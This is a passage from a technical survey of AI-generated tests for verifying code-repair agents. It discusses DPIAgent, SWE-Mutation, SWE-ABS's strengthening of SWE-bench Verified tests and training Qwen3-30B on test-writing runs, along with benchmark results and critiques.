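*DPIAgent* (2026) presents a test generator that must write a diagnosis before it writes a test. In the first phase, the agent can explore the code but cannot start on the test. To move on, it must submit a summary with the bug's location and root cause, the expected and actual behaviour, a way to trigger the bug, relevant existing tests, and a plan for the new test. It then loses its special search tools and gets editing tools.

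On the 433 tasks of SWT-Bench Verified, this generator succeeded on 81.8 percent with GPT-5, compared with 72.5 percent for SWE-agent, on which it is built. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was much smaller, from 76.9 to 79.0 percent. Removing only the written summary lowered the Opus result to 75.5 percent and the GPT-5-mini result from 74.3 to 70.9 percent.

This is some of the more direct evidence that a written diagnosis leads to better tests, but it is limited because the agent without a summary still had everything it had found while exploring. Asking for the same summary in SWE-agent's ordinary prompt lowered the GPT-5-mini result from 60.1 percent to 55.0, so separating the work into phases seems to matter more than writing the summary. The reported results don't include how many diagnoses were correct.

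The system then chooses among six candidate tests with a version of e-Otter++'s method, using three trial patches from SWE-agent. It picks the test that is fail-to-pass with the most trial patches and uses coverage only to break ties. This raised the success rate by 8.0 points with GPT-5-mini, 4.4 points with GPT-5 (to 86.2 percent) and 2.4 points with Claude Opus 4.5.

Success here again means fail-to-pass with the reference patch, so the gains don't show that the chosen tests reject more wrong patches. Ranking tests by how many trial patches they pass with is a good way to remove patch-specific tests, but it could also favour tests that accept wrong patches. Suppose the three trial patches for the date bug are the corrected key, the page that empties the cache, and the English bypass. If test A passes with all three, test B with two, and test M with one, the system would choose test A,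 the weakest of them.

The problem is worse if all the trial patches share the agent's mistake. If all three edit `change_language`, test L passes with every patch and test A fails with every patch, so the system discards test A, which reproduces the actual complaint. A team could guard against this by getting trial patches from a model that hasn't seen the diagnosis and ranking only the tests that have already rejected a symptom patch. Nobody appears to have tried that combination.

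### Generating wrong patches automatically

Programmers have long checked their tests by adding small deliberate errors to working code and seeing whether any test fails. Language models can write more convincing errors. Lu and colleagues report that the benchmark *SWE-Mutation* (2026) has 2,636 such wrong patches for 800 tasks in ten programming languages. It has no pool of correct patches, though, so a test like C would do very well on it.

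Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used generated wrong patches to strengthen the official tests of SWE-bench Verified. Their procedure goes like this:

1. A model writes additional tests from the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests. It then looks for tests that depend on details of the reference patch and makes them more general.
2. A program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the patched lines or depend on them. The model adds tests for any that no test runs yet.
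3. The model writes up to two altered versions of the reference patch, which should pass the official tests but contain a subtle fault.
4. Three models vote on whether each altered patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the reference patch.
5. If a faulty patch passes all the tests, the model writes a test that rejects it. If an equivalent patch fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

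One task involves a file format in the astronomy library Astropy that uses the word "NO" to mark a missing value. The library accepted only capitals, and the fix had to make it accept any mixture of upper and lower case. An altered patch accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". The official tests used only the first two spellings, so the altered patch passed, which showed that the tests didn't cover mixed case.

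The team then ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the official tests. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8 percent) failed the new tests. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

| Tests added | Tasks with at least one newly rejected patch, of 500 | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests only | 190 | 10.3 points |
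| With tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests against generated wrong patches | 251 | 14.6 points |

Running more of the code helped a little, and the generated wrong patches helped considerably more. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handle the main case but miss others. Incomplete fixes are the closest match to symptom patches, so this result is encouraging for the use of deliberate symptom patches as controls.

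The researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 had new tests that wrongly required details of the reference patch, even though the procedure includes two steps meant to prevent this. One of these tasks involved a crash in the test framework pytest when it tried to display binary data. The reference patch happened to limit the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test required that limit. The researchers corrected these tests before reporting their main results. Leaving out the 53 tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, a rejection rate of 15.2 percent.

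One reason for the failures may be that some of the equivalent patches were too similar to the reference patch. In the paper's example from Matplotlib, the model tried to write a faulty patch but produced one that differed from the reference patch only by a missing comment. No test of the program's behaviour could accept the reference patch and reject this one, so such a patch can't be used to show that a test is patch-specific.

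Some of the rejections are also debatable. In a Django task, 25 patches failed a new test because they didn't convert a database password to text, which matters only if somebody configures the password as a number. The reference patch does the conversion, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, though a PatchDiff reviewer might have called them uncertain.

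The procedure cost about $2.50 and took 18.5 minutes per task, which would be acceptable for an important bug. But it needs a reference patch, which a new bug doesn't have. A team could alter the agent's patch instead, but if that patch is wrong, the models would compare every altered version with a wrong standard. A team could also use the diagnosis to define a wrong patch as one that leaves the stated fault in place. Then nobody has to assume the agent's patch is right, although the diagnosis may still be false. Nobody seems to have tested either variant. A team that tries one would have only one set of tests to inspect for patch-specific details, which is much less work than reading 500 sets.

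### Training models to write more selective tests

Lu and colleagues also used their scores to choose training data. They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, on recorded repair runs, then added runs in which a stronger model had written tests. They selected these test-writing runs by the fail-to-pass rule in one version, and by how well the tests judged many correct and incorrect patches in another. None of the training data came from projects in the benchmarks.

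| Test-writing runs added | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches rejected | Everything right | Issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 20.8% | 1.3% | 67.5% |
| 2 billion tokens, selected by the fail-to-pass rule | 44.0% | 59.0% | 2.3% | 69.5% |
| 2 billion tokens, selected by judging many patches | 50.3% | 64.4% | 3.2% | 70.2% |
| 4 billion tokens, selected by judging many patches | 51.6% | 72.1% | 3.9% | 71.8% |

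Judging many patches looks like the better way to select examples, but the researchers compared each version only with the model without test-writing runs, so its advantage over the other selection method is uncertain. Most of the improvement came from adding test-writing runs, however they were selected. The model also became somewhat better at repair. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Xu and Wu, by contrast, better tests or better feedback during a run barely changed the number of issues resolved.
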